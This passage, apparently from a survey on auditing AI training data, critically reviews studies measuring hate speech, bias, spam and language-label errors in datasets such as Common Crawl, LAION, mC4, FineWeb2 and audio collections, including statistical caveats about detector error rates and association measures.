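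Luccioni and Viviano did not measure the detectors' error rates on web pages, so nobody can correct the totals. A detector that wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless pages would flag about 4 per cent of all pages even if almost none contained hate speech. Requiring ten hateful terms rather than one also reduces the count by a factor of 15. Sampling error is much smaller, at about 0.02 percentage points, because the audit covered nearly six million pages. The audit is good evidence that Common Crawl contains several kinds of hate speech, but 4 to 6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of its prevalence.

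### Hateful captions in LAION-400M and LAION-2B

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, asked whether a larger dataset contains proportionally more hate. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion pairs of images and captions. LAION had split the datasets into 32 and 128 files, respectively. The team took 100,000 random captions from each file, or 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.

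They ran the captions through Pysentimiento, an open-source classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for being hateful, for targeting a specific person or group, and for being aggressive. The hate content rate is the percentage of captions whose score exceeds a threshold. In the combined version, a caption counts if any of its three scores does:

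hate content rate = 100 × captions with any score above the threshold ÷ captions sampled

At a threshold of 0.5, the combined rate was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M (95 per cent interval 0.292 to 0.304) and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en (0.341 to 0.347). The rate was higher in the larger dataset at every threshold and for all three scores. At a rate of 0.344 per cent, LAION-2B-en would have about 8 million flagged captions, roughly a million more than at LAION-400M's rate.

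Birhane and colleagues report an increase of nearly 12 per cent. They calculated this cautious figure by comparing the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The central estimates differ by about 15 per cent, or 46 captions per 100,000.

The datasets differed in more than size. LAION kept a pair only if the CLIP model gave the image and caption a high enough similarity score, and it lowered the minimum from 0.30 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the larger dataset's higher rate of harmful content. They also suspect that the larger dataset drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. The results therefore don't show that growth alone would have raised the rate.

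The rates are so low that false positives could account for most of them. Some of the captions Birhane and colleagues print as examples are violent pornography, but two others that exceed the threshold are a joke about burning a pair of trousers and a T-shirt slogan that begins "shut up". The audit includes no estimate of how often the classifier was wrong.

Comparing two collections with one detector is more reliable than measuring either alone. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about drug discovery, gives the algebra. If the error rates are the same in both collections, the false-positive term drops out of the difference:

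*q*₂ − *q*₁ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

The multiplier is less than 1 for any imperfect detector, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. The true proportional increase could also be much larger. For example, if the detector wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of harmless captions in each dataset and caught 80 per cent of harmful ones, true prevalence would have risen from about 0.12 to 0.18 per cent, an increase of almost half.

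This depends on the error rates being equal. If the larger dataset had more slogans and product names that the classifier wrongly flags, a rise of only 0.05 points in the false-positive rate would explain the whole difference. Checking a few hundred flagged captions from each dataset by hand would have helped settle this.

The same caution applies to other comparisons. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of the training text for their contest, in which models train on no more than 100 million words. The audit found a higher share of toxic sentences in this text than in the training data of larger models such as BERT. The contest's text includes film subtitles and recorded conversations, and a detector may make different mistakes on these. However, models trained on the text had also produced hate speech, and the organisers released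 a detoxified version.

### Wording and harm

The hate content rate measures the wording of captions, not harm. The classifier doesn't process the images. It might flag a museum's photograph of a racist sign because the caption quotes the sign, and it would pass a degrading picture with a bland caption.

The main reply is that a model trained on image-caption pairs learns from the wording. If an ordinary photograph of a woman has a caption about sexual violence, the model may learn to connect the two, and a filter that looks only at images will keep the pair. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the team's audit, found captions like this beside inoffensive pictures. It also compared the caption scores with LAION's own scores for unsafe images and found weak correlations of 0.227 for hateful captions, 0.215 for targeted ones and 0.076 for aggressive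 ones. About 6 per cent of the images that LAION's classifier rated unsafe had a caption rated hateful, compared with 0.24 per cent of the rest. Because the rest are far more numerous, removing the images rated unsafe would still leave many hateful captions.

This is a good reason to check captions, but a T-shirt slogan still counts as much as a description of rape in the rate. Birhane and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish raw scores from several text and image detectors and let users set thresholds for their own use.

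### How models trained on the two datasets labelled faces

Birhane and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on the two datasets. These models score how well a picture matches a sentence. The test used 597 standardised portraits of people who had consented and stated their own race and gender. Each model assigned each portrait one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

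They first tested ViT-L-14, a large design. The version trained on LAION-400M labelled 18.6 per cent of the portraits "human being", and the version trained on LAION-2B-en labelled 9.4 per cent that way. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14.0 to 77.4 per cent, and the share of Black women from 21.2 to 41.3 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet, the usual measure of progress, improved from 73.9 to 75.4 per cent.

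*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 14 models, added smaller model designs, and its results were more complicated. The table shows the percentage of men labelled "criminal" by models trained on LAION-400M and by those trained on LAION-2B-en.

| Design | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99.5, then 79.6 | 98.1, then 51.0 | 89.3, then 33.3 | 88.9, then 9.6 |
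| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89.0, then 49.5 | 84.1, then 38.5 | 62.6, then 26.9 | 41.8, then 9.6 |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12.4, then 77.4 | 1.9, then 71.2 | 8.1, then 61.3 | 0.0, then 28.9 |

When trained on the larger dataset, the large design applied the label "criminal" much more often, while both small designs applied it less often. All three designs learned from the same two sets of captions, so the higher rate of hate content can't by itself explain the change. With either dataset, every design labelled Black men "criminal" most often and Asian men least often.

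The test's results also depend on its set-up, since a model must choose one of the eight labels even if none fits well. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, sentence wording or model designs could reverse the results. They add that details of training beyond their control, such as the number of passes through the data, probably mattered too. The models in the follow-up almost never chose the animal labels. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, similarly reports that its own models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1 per cent of faces in any group.

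## Searching for problems nobody listed in advance

Volunteers reading lines from mC4, a web dataset in about 100 languages, discovered that a collection labelled Hawaiian was largely in Twi, a language of Ghana. A hate-speech detector could not have revealed this, and nobody had built a detector that could, because nobody had suspected the problem. An auditor can find unsuspected problems by reading random samples, counting whatever is unusually common, or having a language model explore the data.

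### Reading a hundred lines

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from 205 language-specific collections in five public datasets. Two of the datasets contain ordinary web text (OSCAR and mC4), and three contain sentences paired with translations (CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix). The volunteers usually read 100 random lines per collection and marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. They also flagged offensive or pornographic text. These categories mostly concern quality rather than harm, but they are broad enough to catch unexpected problems.

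Fifteen samples contained no correct lines, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87 samples. In 11 of CCAligned's languages, more than a tenth of the lines were pornographic. Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the language labels of a sixth dataset, JW300, and found 48 collections labelled as sign languages that held written text, mostly English or Spanish. The crawled pages had probably included videos with sign-language interpretation.

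Averages had hidden much of this. In mC4, 72 per cent of lines were correct when every language counted equally, but 93 per cent were correct when languages were weighted by size. The eight largest languages make up 63 per cent of mC4's lines, and nearly all of their lines were correct. Developers had also tested their datasets mainly on large languages, so they had little chance of noticing the failures in small ones.

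Readers could often judge whether a line was correct without knowing the language. In CCAligned, people who didn't speak a language agreed with speakers on 79 per cent of lines. But Kreutzer and colleagues did not check agreement on which lines were offensive, and someone working with a dictionary can recognise the wrong language much more easily than a local slur. The rates of offensive text they report (at most 0.14 per cent in any dataset, counting languages equally) are therefore weak evidence that the datasets contained little of it.

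A sample of 100 lines is likely to reveal only common problems. A problem that affects 3 per cent of lines has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects one line in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that everyone read a sample before using or releasing a dataset. This is good advice because it takes little time. An English speaker could read 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes, although 100 lines in an unfamiliar language could take two hours.

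### Counting and searching whole datasets

Software can scan every document in a dataset, though it can't understand the text as a reader would. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching text and applied them to ten datasets, including C4, LAION-2B-en and The Pile.

Some of the counts revealed oddities that nobody had specified in advance. Document lengths should form a smooth curve, so a spike at one length suggests that a machine generated or cut the text. Nearly 1 per cent of The Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a collection of mathematics exercises to that length. In C4, spikes revealed pages that a reverse phone lookup site had generated from a template, each for a different phone number. C4 has no exact duplicates, so a search for identical documents would have missed these pages.

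Auditors can also count repeated text without knowing what problem they are looking for. More than half of LAION-2B-en's captions are duplicates, and the most common one, "Front Cover", occurs about a million times. Dolma's builders used the tools while assembling their dataset, and Elazar and colleagues report that this exposed bugs in Dolma's deduplication.

Searching is different because someone has to supply a query. A full-text index, like the index of a book, lists every document that contains a given word and where the word appears in it. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built one for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from a filtered version of FineWeb2. On the German text, an exact phrase search took less than a tenth of a second on average, and one that allowed for misspellings took about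 3.5 seconds. An index can find a phrase that occurs in only one document, which a 1 per cent sample would miss 99 times in 100.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues took their queries from lists, including a dictionary of slurs and a set of misinformation phrases generated by ChatGPT. They tried the phrases on part of an English dataset they were also indexing. The highest-ranked page for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism" presented the claim as proven, but another of the top five answered the question with "No", and a third reported that a court had found no evidence for the claim. The index retrieves such pages quickly, but someone still has to read them to tell which ones promote the claim.

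A larger index has the same limitation. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a Swiss language model. Indexing took less than 0.1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model. They searched for the words on the "bad words" list that C4's builders had used as a filter. The three most frequent English matches were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", which together occurred about 252 million times. They conclude that developers can't remove such general words everywhere without severely damaging the model.

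Low counts can mislead too. The search found only about 100 matches in Kabyle, a language of Algeria, but the list has 22 Kabyle terms and 403 English ones, and the dataset has far less text in Kabyle than in English. The count is therefore weak evidence of how common abuse is in Kabyle, though Altemir Mariñas and colleagues take the lower counts in smaller languages as a sign that these contain less harmful content.

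### Letting frequent phrases surface

Auditors can find suspicious phrases without a word list by looking through a tokenizer's vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build this vocabulary, starts with small units such as single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. If thousands of websites repeat a phrase, it can become a single token. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from pornography, gambling and spam sites.

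Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, turned this accident into an audit method, Sampled-BPE. It has four steps:

1. The auditor reads documents from the start of the dataset until the sample is large enough. This is much faster than picking documents at random, and in a test it gave almost the same results.
2. The auditor trains a BPE tokenizer on the sample and counts how often each token occurs.
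3. Software looks up each token online. A language model, which Zhang and colleagues trained on experts' labels, uses the search results to label the token as normal, adult, gambling, gaming, online video or anomalous. It agreed with the experts on 97.3 per cent of test tokens.
4. The auditor adds up the frequencies of the tokens in each category.

The online search matters because the words may look innocent. "Old driver" is slang for someone who knows where to find pornography. The Chinese words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" are harmless separately, so nobody would put either on a blocklist, but together they form the name of a gambling brand.

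A tokenizer trained on a 0.25 per cent sample recovered 76.8 per cent of the tokens produced by one trained on the full dataset. The estimated category shares had a relative error of 4.25 per cent. Using the sample made training the tokenizer and counting tokens 148 times faster and reduced memory use for those steps by a factor of 36. These figures exclude looking up and classifying the tokens.

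Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the Chinese text in 11 open datasets. They counted every category except "normal" as pollution, and calculated its share only among tokens with at least three Chinese characters. By this measure, 83.4 per cent of OSCAR was polluted, mostly with adult content, and 25.4 per cent of mC4, mostly with gambling. Pollution was between 2.0 and 5.0 per cent in four other datasets, and between 0.50 and 0.75 per cent in the five cleanest, which were all built specifically for Chinese.

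They also examined a 1 per cent sample of the Chinese text in one Common Crawl archive from each February between 2021 and 2026. The table gives percentages on the same basis.

| Year | All pollution | Adult | Gambling | Online video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.4 | 24.7 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 61.9 | 54.5 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 2023 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 38.0 | 30.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
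| 2026 | 79.5 | 68.7 | 0.2 | 8.4 |

The calculation behind these figures leaves out much of the ordinary vocabulary, because most Chinese words have one or two characters, but it counts the stock phrases of pornography sites in full. The 2026 figure therefore doesn't mean that four-fifths of Chinese web pages are polluted, and Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they say that 68.72 per cent of the archive is adult content. The large swings are probably real changes in what Common Crawl collected, but one archive a year isn't enough to tell whether the web itself changed as much.

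The results for the cleanest datasets are also less certain than they look. To test how much classification errors matter, Zhang and colleagues randomly changed 2.68 per cent of the labels, matching the classifier's error rate. The total for Common Crawl rose by at most 1.55 percentage points. They did not report this test for the cleaner datasets, where wrongly labelled normal tokens would matter much more. The same changes would raise the total for WuDao, the cleanest, from 0.50 to about 3.2 per cent. The method can distinguish OSCAR from WuDao, but it cannot rank the datasets with totals below 1 per cent.

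The method's clearest advantage is that it keeps up with new vocabulary. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 datasets, 96.4 per cent appeared in only one dataset, so a blocklist taken from one would miss most of the polluted phrases in another. An auditor can repeat the method on each new crawl.

Sampled-BPE can find only phrases that are frequent enough to become tokens, so it would miss a rare but serious threat. It also works best in languages written without spaces. Zhang and colleagues compared Chinese and English vocabularies of 150,000 tokens and counted 76,404 polluted tokens in Chinese but only 413 in English, most of them single words such as "porn" and "casino". This doesn't necessarily mean pollution is rarer in English, because typical polluted phrases in English contain spaces and the tokenizer keeps the words separate.

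### An agent with no list of defects

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had a language-model agent (a model that chooses and uses software tools over many steps) search the Slovak part of FineWeb2 for problems. These 26.5 million documents had already passed through the same filters as FineWeb2's other languages, but nobody had audited them in depth.

The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, had 11 read-only tools that let it count documents by website or date, draw random documents that met a condition, and test a rule for picking out defective ones. It could read at most 300 documents in a run, but counting documents did not use up that limit. Its instructions named no defects, and a script checked them for 41 terms that might have revealed one. For each finding, the agent had to write a rule that retrieved the affected documents, measure how many there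 were, and record what the rule retrieved by mistake.

Three runs produced seven findings in total. Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84 and used 173 to 197 of the 300 readings. To check the findings, Šuppa and colleagues mixed documents from each one with random documents. A native speaker then labelled each document's language and usefulness without knowing where it came from. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or was junk.

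| Finding | Rule | Share of documents | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance content farm | Hosted on Google's free Firebase service | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult "word salad" | At least 3 matches with a profanity list | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult keyword pages | The same, excluding Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult doorway pages | More than 5 matches with the profanity list | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
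| Machine-translated articles | Site name begins with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | Three language classifiers all say Czech | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | The same, excluding the content farm | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |

The labels supported six of the seven findings, while only 2 of 25 randomly chosen documents were defective. Those six findings cover three distinct problems, because the adult rules overlap and the two Czech rules differ only in whether they include the content farm. One reader labeled 12 to 21 documents per finding, so the rate for each finding is rough. Nobody measured how many similar documents the rules missed.

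The largest problem, found in all three runs, was a content farm of 1.4 million pages stitched together from scraps of text about money, cryptocurrency and other subjects. These pages make up 5.32 per cent of the documents but 12.3 per cent of the words, and in one crawl from early 2023 they made up 38.7 per cent of the documents. FineWeb2's filters missed them because the language classifier accepted them as Slovak and no two were similar enough to count as duplicates.

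Stricter settings would have increased the farm's share of the dataset. Šuppa and colleagues tried requiring a higher language score, fewer near-copies and agreement from three other language classifiers. Under these settings, 86.6 per cent of the farm's pages would pass, compared with 52.0 per cent of all other documents, so the farm's share would rise from 5.3 to about 8.6 per cent.

### What the agent added

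Once the agent has written the rules, applying them doesn't require a language model. Running the full set of tests on all 26.5 million documents took 0.7 seconds. Having the same model classify every document would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, which would have to be paid again for each new crawl. The tests are fast because they use information that others had already computed, such as language scores and matches with a profanity list. They can show whether a known problem has grown, but they can't detect a new one.

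Šuppa and colleagues also tested whether the agent found more than the same model would by reading a fixed sample. They gave the model 300 documents chosen in one of four ways: at random, by lowest language score, by disagreement between language classifiers, or by number of near-copies. The model was given only the first 400 characters of each document and had no tools. The native speaker's labels supported four of the model's rules from the low-score sample, two from each of the other samples, and two or three from each agent run. The low-score sample cost $1.03, less than half the cost of the cheapest agent run.

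The low-score sample's lead is small. Its fourth rule, for English text, counted only after Šuppa and colleagues restored seven labels they had lost while compiling the results. Four of those seven documents were defective. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that the agent finds more defects than simpler sampling does. A problem as common as the content farm is hard to miss, since a random sample of 300 documents would include about 16 of its pages.

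The agent gave exact counts, explained how the defects got past the filters, and provided rules it had tested on further documents. A curator would otherwise have to do this work by hand. The agent also found the adult spam, which the model reading the fixed samples never reported in a form that the labels confirmed. That model did find an advertising widget pasted into unrelated sites, which the agent missed.

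### Deciding which findings are harms

The lack of a target task matters less for most of these findings, because an auditor can recommend removing the text without knowing what a model will be used for. Someone building a Slovak translator, search engine or chatbot will rarely want scrambled finance articles or Czech text labelled as Slovak, and few uses need thousands of pages of pornographic keywords.

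Poor data can also harm people even when it contains no insults. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of correct lines with the quality of a translation model trained partly on the same data. Languages with cleaner data tended to have better translations (a rank correlation of 0.44), although the amount of data mattered more. They also warn of "representation washing", in which a long list of supported languages makes a field look fairer than it is. For example, a collection labelled Zambian Sign Language that contains only English adds to the list but doesn't help people who use that language.

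But a defect isn't always a harm. Zhang and colleagues count the name of a popular mobile game, *Honor of Kings*, and the phrase "watch online" as "pollution". In the cleanest Chinese datasets, the largest category is usually "anomalous", which includes meaningless fragments such as "one's own little". These may waste computing power, but it is hard to say whom they hurt. Zhang and colleagues say their categories don't cover toxicity, political bias or personal information, which usually depend on a whole sentence or record.

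An open-ended search can also miss harms because its instructions define what counts as a problem. The Slovak agent had to look for documents that were "wrong, misleading, or unusable given what the corpus claims to be". The corpus was described as Slovak text for training language models and studying the language. A fluent racist essay in Slovak would fit that description, so the agent would have had little reason to report it.

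The one finding that the native speaker's labels did not support concerned machine-translated pages. These were mostly dubious articles about health and lifestyle, which the agent traced to Russian originals. The labelling instructions asked whether a document was useful Slovak text and allowed decent translations, so nearly all the pages passed. Nobody checked whether the medical advice was right. Bad advice from a model trained on these 73,835 articles would harm a patient more than a garbled sentence from the content farm.

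Elazar and colleagues reported the phone lookup pages in C4 as near-duplicates, which is a data quality problem. The people whose numbers were listed might see the pages as a breach of privacy, and deleting all but one as copies would still leave one person's number in the dataset.

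## Describing who is in the data and how they are portrayed

An auditor who doesn't know what a dataset will be used for can still ask the same questions about every dataset. Answers to questions about people may reveal portrayals that a search for slurs or junk text would miss. For example, most of the pages that mention older people could be about illness, even if no single page insults them.

### Measuring data without a task

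Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data*, proposed a more general form of this idea. They wanted developers to measure datasets much as people measure an object's length or weight. They define a data measurement as a number, calculated from the data's contents, that expresses how much of some property the data have. Many such measurements need no labels, so an auditor can make them without knowing the task. They sorted these measurements into five families.

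| Family | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How different two items or collections are | Number of single-letter edits that turn one word into another |
| Density | How tightly items cluster | Average similarity between an item and its neighbours |
| Diversity | How varied the items are | Number of distinct words relative to the amount of text |
| Tendency | Typical values and their spread | Average sentence length |
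| Association | How strongly two things go together | Whether "woman" and "smile" occur together more than chance would predict |

Many of these numbers depend on a model trained on other data. Perplexity, for instance, measures how well a language model predicts a text, so it varies with the model and can reflect that model's biases. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a number can make somebody's choice of what to measure seem more objective than it is. Most of the measurements also have no direct connection to harm. The average sentence length of a dataset, for example, does not show how it portrays people.

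### Three questions about people

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues at Google (2023) built on this proposal by choosing measurements that concern people and organising them under three questions. SoUnD stands for social representation in unstructured data. A revised version appeared in 2024.

The auditor checks whether people appear in the data by looking for faces, names and other identifying details. The auditor also looks for signs of social groups, such as identity terms ("woman", "Muslim"), pronouns, dialect and skin tone.

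*What is in the data?* This question covers content that could be sensitive no matter who appears with it, including offensive speech and sexual or violent images. It also covers the mix of topics and the websites, countries, languages and years that the data come from.

The auditor examines which content accompanies which groups. A dataset could mention two nationalities equally often but mention one of them mainly in crime reports. Separate counts of nationalities and topics would not reveal this.

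The 2023 version lists 30 analyses and describes each in a standard form, with fields for planning the work and recording the result. The table shows three of them.

| Field | Pronouns | Dialect | Identity terms and sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Count gendered pronouns | Find the share of documents in each language or dialect that later applications should support | Count how often each term accompanies a sexual image |
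| Object of analysis | The text itself | A classifier's guesses about the text | A term list and a classifier's guesses about the images |
| Effort | Low | High | Low |
| Dependencies | List of pronouns | Dialect classifier | Image classifier |
| Output | Distribution of pronouns | Share of each language or dialect | Share of sexual images for each term |
| Action | Flag the distribution | Flag; consider adding rare dialects or qualifying claims about the model | Flag; consider rebalancing if a trained model shows the same association |

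The "object of analysis" field shows whether a result depends on a classifier, whose own biases could affect it. Díaz and colleagues rate nearly all the analyses as low effort, but those ratings assume tools that exist mainly for English and Western data. They expect other data to take more work, partly because someone has to decide which groups matter in a given society. They knew of no comprehensive dialect classifier and no reliable detector of hateful symbols. A narrower question about dialect is more manageable. For example, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports an audit of six pretraining datasets, including C4 and Dolma, for a skew towards American English.

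The dialect entry also refers to "later applications", so auditors using the framework still need to think about uses, but they can take many measurements before anyone has settled on one.

### How goals and timing decide the response

Díaz and colleagues say that how to respond to a finding depends on the stage of the work and the auditor's goal, which might be to build a dataset, decide how to use one, explain a model's behaviour, or check someone else's dataset.

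| Stage | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| Collecting and processing data | Add data, remove data, tag items, flag a concern for later, or reject the dataset |
| Testing a model | Run extra tests or create new ones |
| Documentation | Warn about limitations or name uses to avoid |
| Release | Restrict use through a licence or limit access |

A team that is still collecting pages can look for more, while an outside auditor may only be able to publish a warning. The type of dataset matters too. Díaz and colleagues think expensive corrections are easier to justify for a test set, which developers use to judge many models, than for a pretraining dataset, where the effect of a change is harder to predict.

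### Older people in C4

Díaz and colleagues demonstrated the framework with "toy examples" in which an imaginary team wants to adapt C4 or LAION-400M for its own training. The C4 example started from earlier findings that AI systems show age bias and that datasets under-represent older adults. The table shows the words and topics most associated with three terms.

| Term | Words | Topics |
|---|---|---|
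| Ageing | anti-aging, wrinkles, collagen, elasticity, age-related | Medical literature, skin care, face care, anti-ageing, nutrition |
| Old age | age-related, middle-aged, degeneration, dementia, ripe | Medical literature, books, health conditions, history, retirement |
| Elderly | dementia, ageing, older, alzheimer, frail | Medical literature, retirement, assisted living, geriatrics, health conditions |

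Terms for old age occurred 110,000 times, and Díaz and colleagues concluded that C4's representation of older people was both low and skewed. The lists are good evidence of a skew towards illness and cosmetics, but the evidence of low representation is weaker because the example includes no count for younger adults. The choice of terms also affects the results, since "grandmother" or "pensioner" would probably have produced more about families and politics. "Ripe" presumably comes from "ripe old age", which is not derogatory.

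Díaz and colleagues first propose collecting or generating more text about older people, ideally while training comparison models to see what the additions change. Removing negative pages would take fewer resources, but in the 2023 version they warn that it could make older people even rarer in the data. In the 2024 version, they say that filtering may be appropriate for specific terms such as "frail". A team that can't change the data could test the trained model for the same associations and, if it finds them, warn users or advise against some uses. Díaz and colleagues did not carry out any of these steps, so the example doesn't show whether the steps would improve a model.

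### Queer identity terms in LAION-400M

Díaz and colleagues examined whether queer identity terms in LAION-400M often appear with sexual content, as earlier research had found in text. They used one classifier to assign topics to the captions and another to detect sexual content in the images. The top three topics for "lesbian" were all pornographic, while those for "transgender" were LGBT subjects, social issues and discrimination. Pornography also dominated the topics for "heterosexuality", so the pattern was not limited to queer terms.

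The proposed action depends on how the dataset will be used. Díaz and colleagues imagined that the team was training an image generator, which would rarely have a good reason to produce sexual pictures, and suggested filtering them out. They added that people have often published sexual material without the consent of the sex workers in it, which is a reason to filter it whatever the use. But filters commonly risk removing text related to minorities, and this one might delete nearly half the occurrences of some identity terms. The team might then need to add other pictures for those terms, or it could instead tag sexual captions so that a model learns to recognise such content without producing it.

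Díaz and colleagues don't report error rates for either classifier. If the topic classifier treats the word "lesbian" as a sign of pornography, it will exaggerate the association between the two. The image classifier partly checks for this because it uses the picture instead of the caption. Neither classifier identifies who is in the pictures. That would require demographic annotation, which researchers have since done for LAION-400M.

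### Measuring the strength of an association

A list of the words that occur most often near "elderly" would start with words like "the" and "of". Auditors therefore usually measure association with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))]

If the auditor counts by sentence, *p*(*x*) is the share of sentences that contain *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. PMI is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict, negative if less often, and zero if they are unrelated. The same formula works for groups of words, such as all the terms for older people.

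Suppose a dataset has a million sentences with these invented counts:

| Sentences about | With "frail" | Without "frail" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Younger people | 40 | 39,960 | 40,000 |
| Anything else | 1,860 | 948,140 | 950,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

"Frail" appears in 0.2 per cent of all sentences, so by chance it would appear in 20 of the 10,000 sentences about older people. It appears in 100, five times as many, so the PMI is log 5, or 1.61 using natural logarithms. For younger people, it would appear in 80 sentences by chance but appears in 40, so the PMI is log 0.5, or −0.69.

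Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, point out that the difference between two such scores is easy to interpret. The word's overall frequency cancels out, which leaves the ratio of its frequencies in the two groups:

1.61 − (−0.69) = log (0.01 ÷ 0.001) = log 10 = 2.30

"Frail" is therefore ten times as common in sentences about older people. Valentini and colleagues also give an approximate 95 per cent interval for words that are rare in both groups. Here it extends 1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/40), or 0.37, on either side of the natural log of the ratio, so the true ratio is probably between 7 and 14. They found that in English Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near words for women as near words for men.

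PMI can exaggerate the importance of rare words. If a word occurs once in the million sentences, and that sentence is about an older person, its PMI is log 100, or 4.6, far higher than the score for "frail". Auditors can avoid this by setting a minimum count. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) repeats a separate warning that word co-occurrence is likely to over-generalise when a dataset is heterogeneous. In C4, medical pages might account for the link between "elderly" and "dementia" even if novels and news reports portray older people differently.

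### The same questions in audio

In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) investigated many of the same questions in audio datasets. They did not apply SoUnD, but their audit is a useful test of whether such questions work in another medium. They searched a year of research papers, up to May 2024, and found 175 datasets, 99 of which appeared in only one paper. They then took the five most used and five largest datasets in each of three categories: speech, music and other sounds. They removed any that were not freely available, shared a source with a larger dataset, or were too small, specialised or sparsely transcribed.

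Nine datasets remained, including AudioSet, which has two million ten-second clips from YouTube; LibriVox, in which volunteers read out-of-copyright books; and Mozilla's Common Voice, in which volunteers read single sentences.

Most of the measurements used transcripts. In a 2024 version covering seven of the datasets, Agnew and colleagues transcribed the two music-recording collections and more than 50,000 AudioSet clips with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They then applied methods developed for text, including PMI, a profanity list, and the identity keywords that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. To detect toxic sentences, they used Pysentimento, the classifier that Birhane and colleagues had run on LAION's captions.

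In all the datasets except Common Voice, "man" was two to ten times as common as "woman". Part of this gap may come from other meanings of "man", such as humanity. Words for women had stronger associations with "baby", "beauty" and a sexist insult, and words for men with "dead" and "power". In the 2024 version, the examples for men were "war" and "kill", so the broad pattern was similar. Methods based on co-occurrence work worst for the groups that a dataset mentions least. Agnew and colleagues could not measure the associations of "nonbinary", for example, because it occurred only 24 times.

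Every dataset contained some profanity. LibriVox, GigaSpeech (a speech collection) and the Free Music Archive had by far the most, with many thousands of racist and anti-queer terms. Agnew and colleagues suggest that LibriVox's old books explain its share. These counts are totals, so they partly reflect each dataset's size. Pysentimento rated about 1 to 3 per cent of each dataset's content as toxic, which amounts to hundreds of hours. Agnew and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 1 per cent of automatic transcriptions are entirely invented, so in the datasets that Whisper transcribed, such errors could be about as common as toxic speech.

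Agnew and colleagues judged that 33 per cent of the music datasets in the wider review, 20 per cent of the speech datasets and 35 per cent of the sound datasets were likely to infringe copyright. These percentages measure risk, because the review counted any dataset scraped from YouTube. Six of the nine audited datasets had licence terms that could restrict training or commercial use. The two checks don't always give the same result. The review classed the Free Music Archive as non-infringing because anyone can download its music, but many of its tracks have licences that forbid commercial use.

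Methods for text could analyze what people said, but not who was speaking. None of the nine datasets documented speakers' race, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and only three recorded gender. Agnew and colleagues instead counted identity keywords, which measures whom people talk about, so a dataset could mention women often and still contain only male voices.

Auditors found some problems only by listening to samples. In AudioSet, they found non-Western music tagged "funny music", a problem that a transcript would not reveal. They also found children talking to the camera in old videos with few views. The datasets contain the voices of tens of thousands of people, sometimes with their names, and someone could use these recordings to imitate the speakers.

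### Choosing among too many associations

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that computing every possible association would produce too many results to handle. The Wikipedia vocabulary that Valentini and colleagues used has 173,056 words, which makes about 15 billion pairs. Significance tests would not narrow these down much in a web dataset, because with billions of sentences even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

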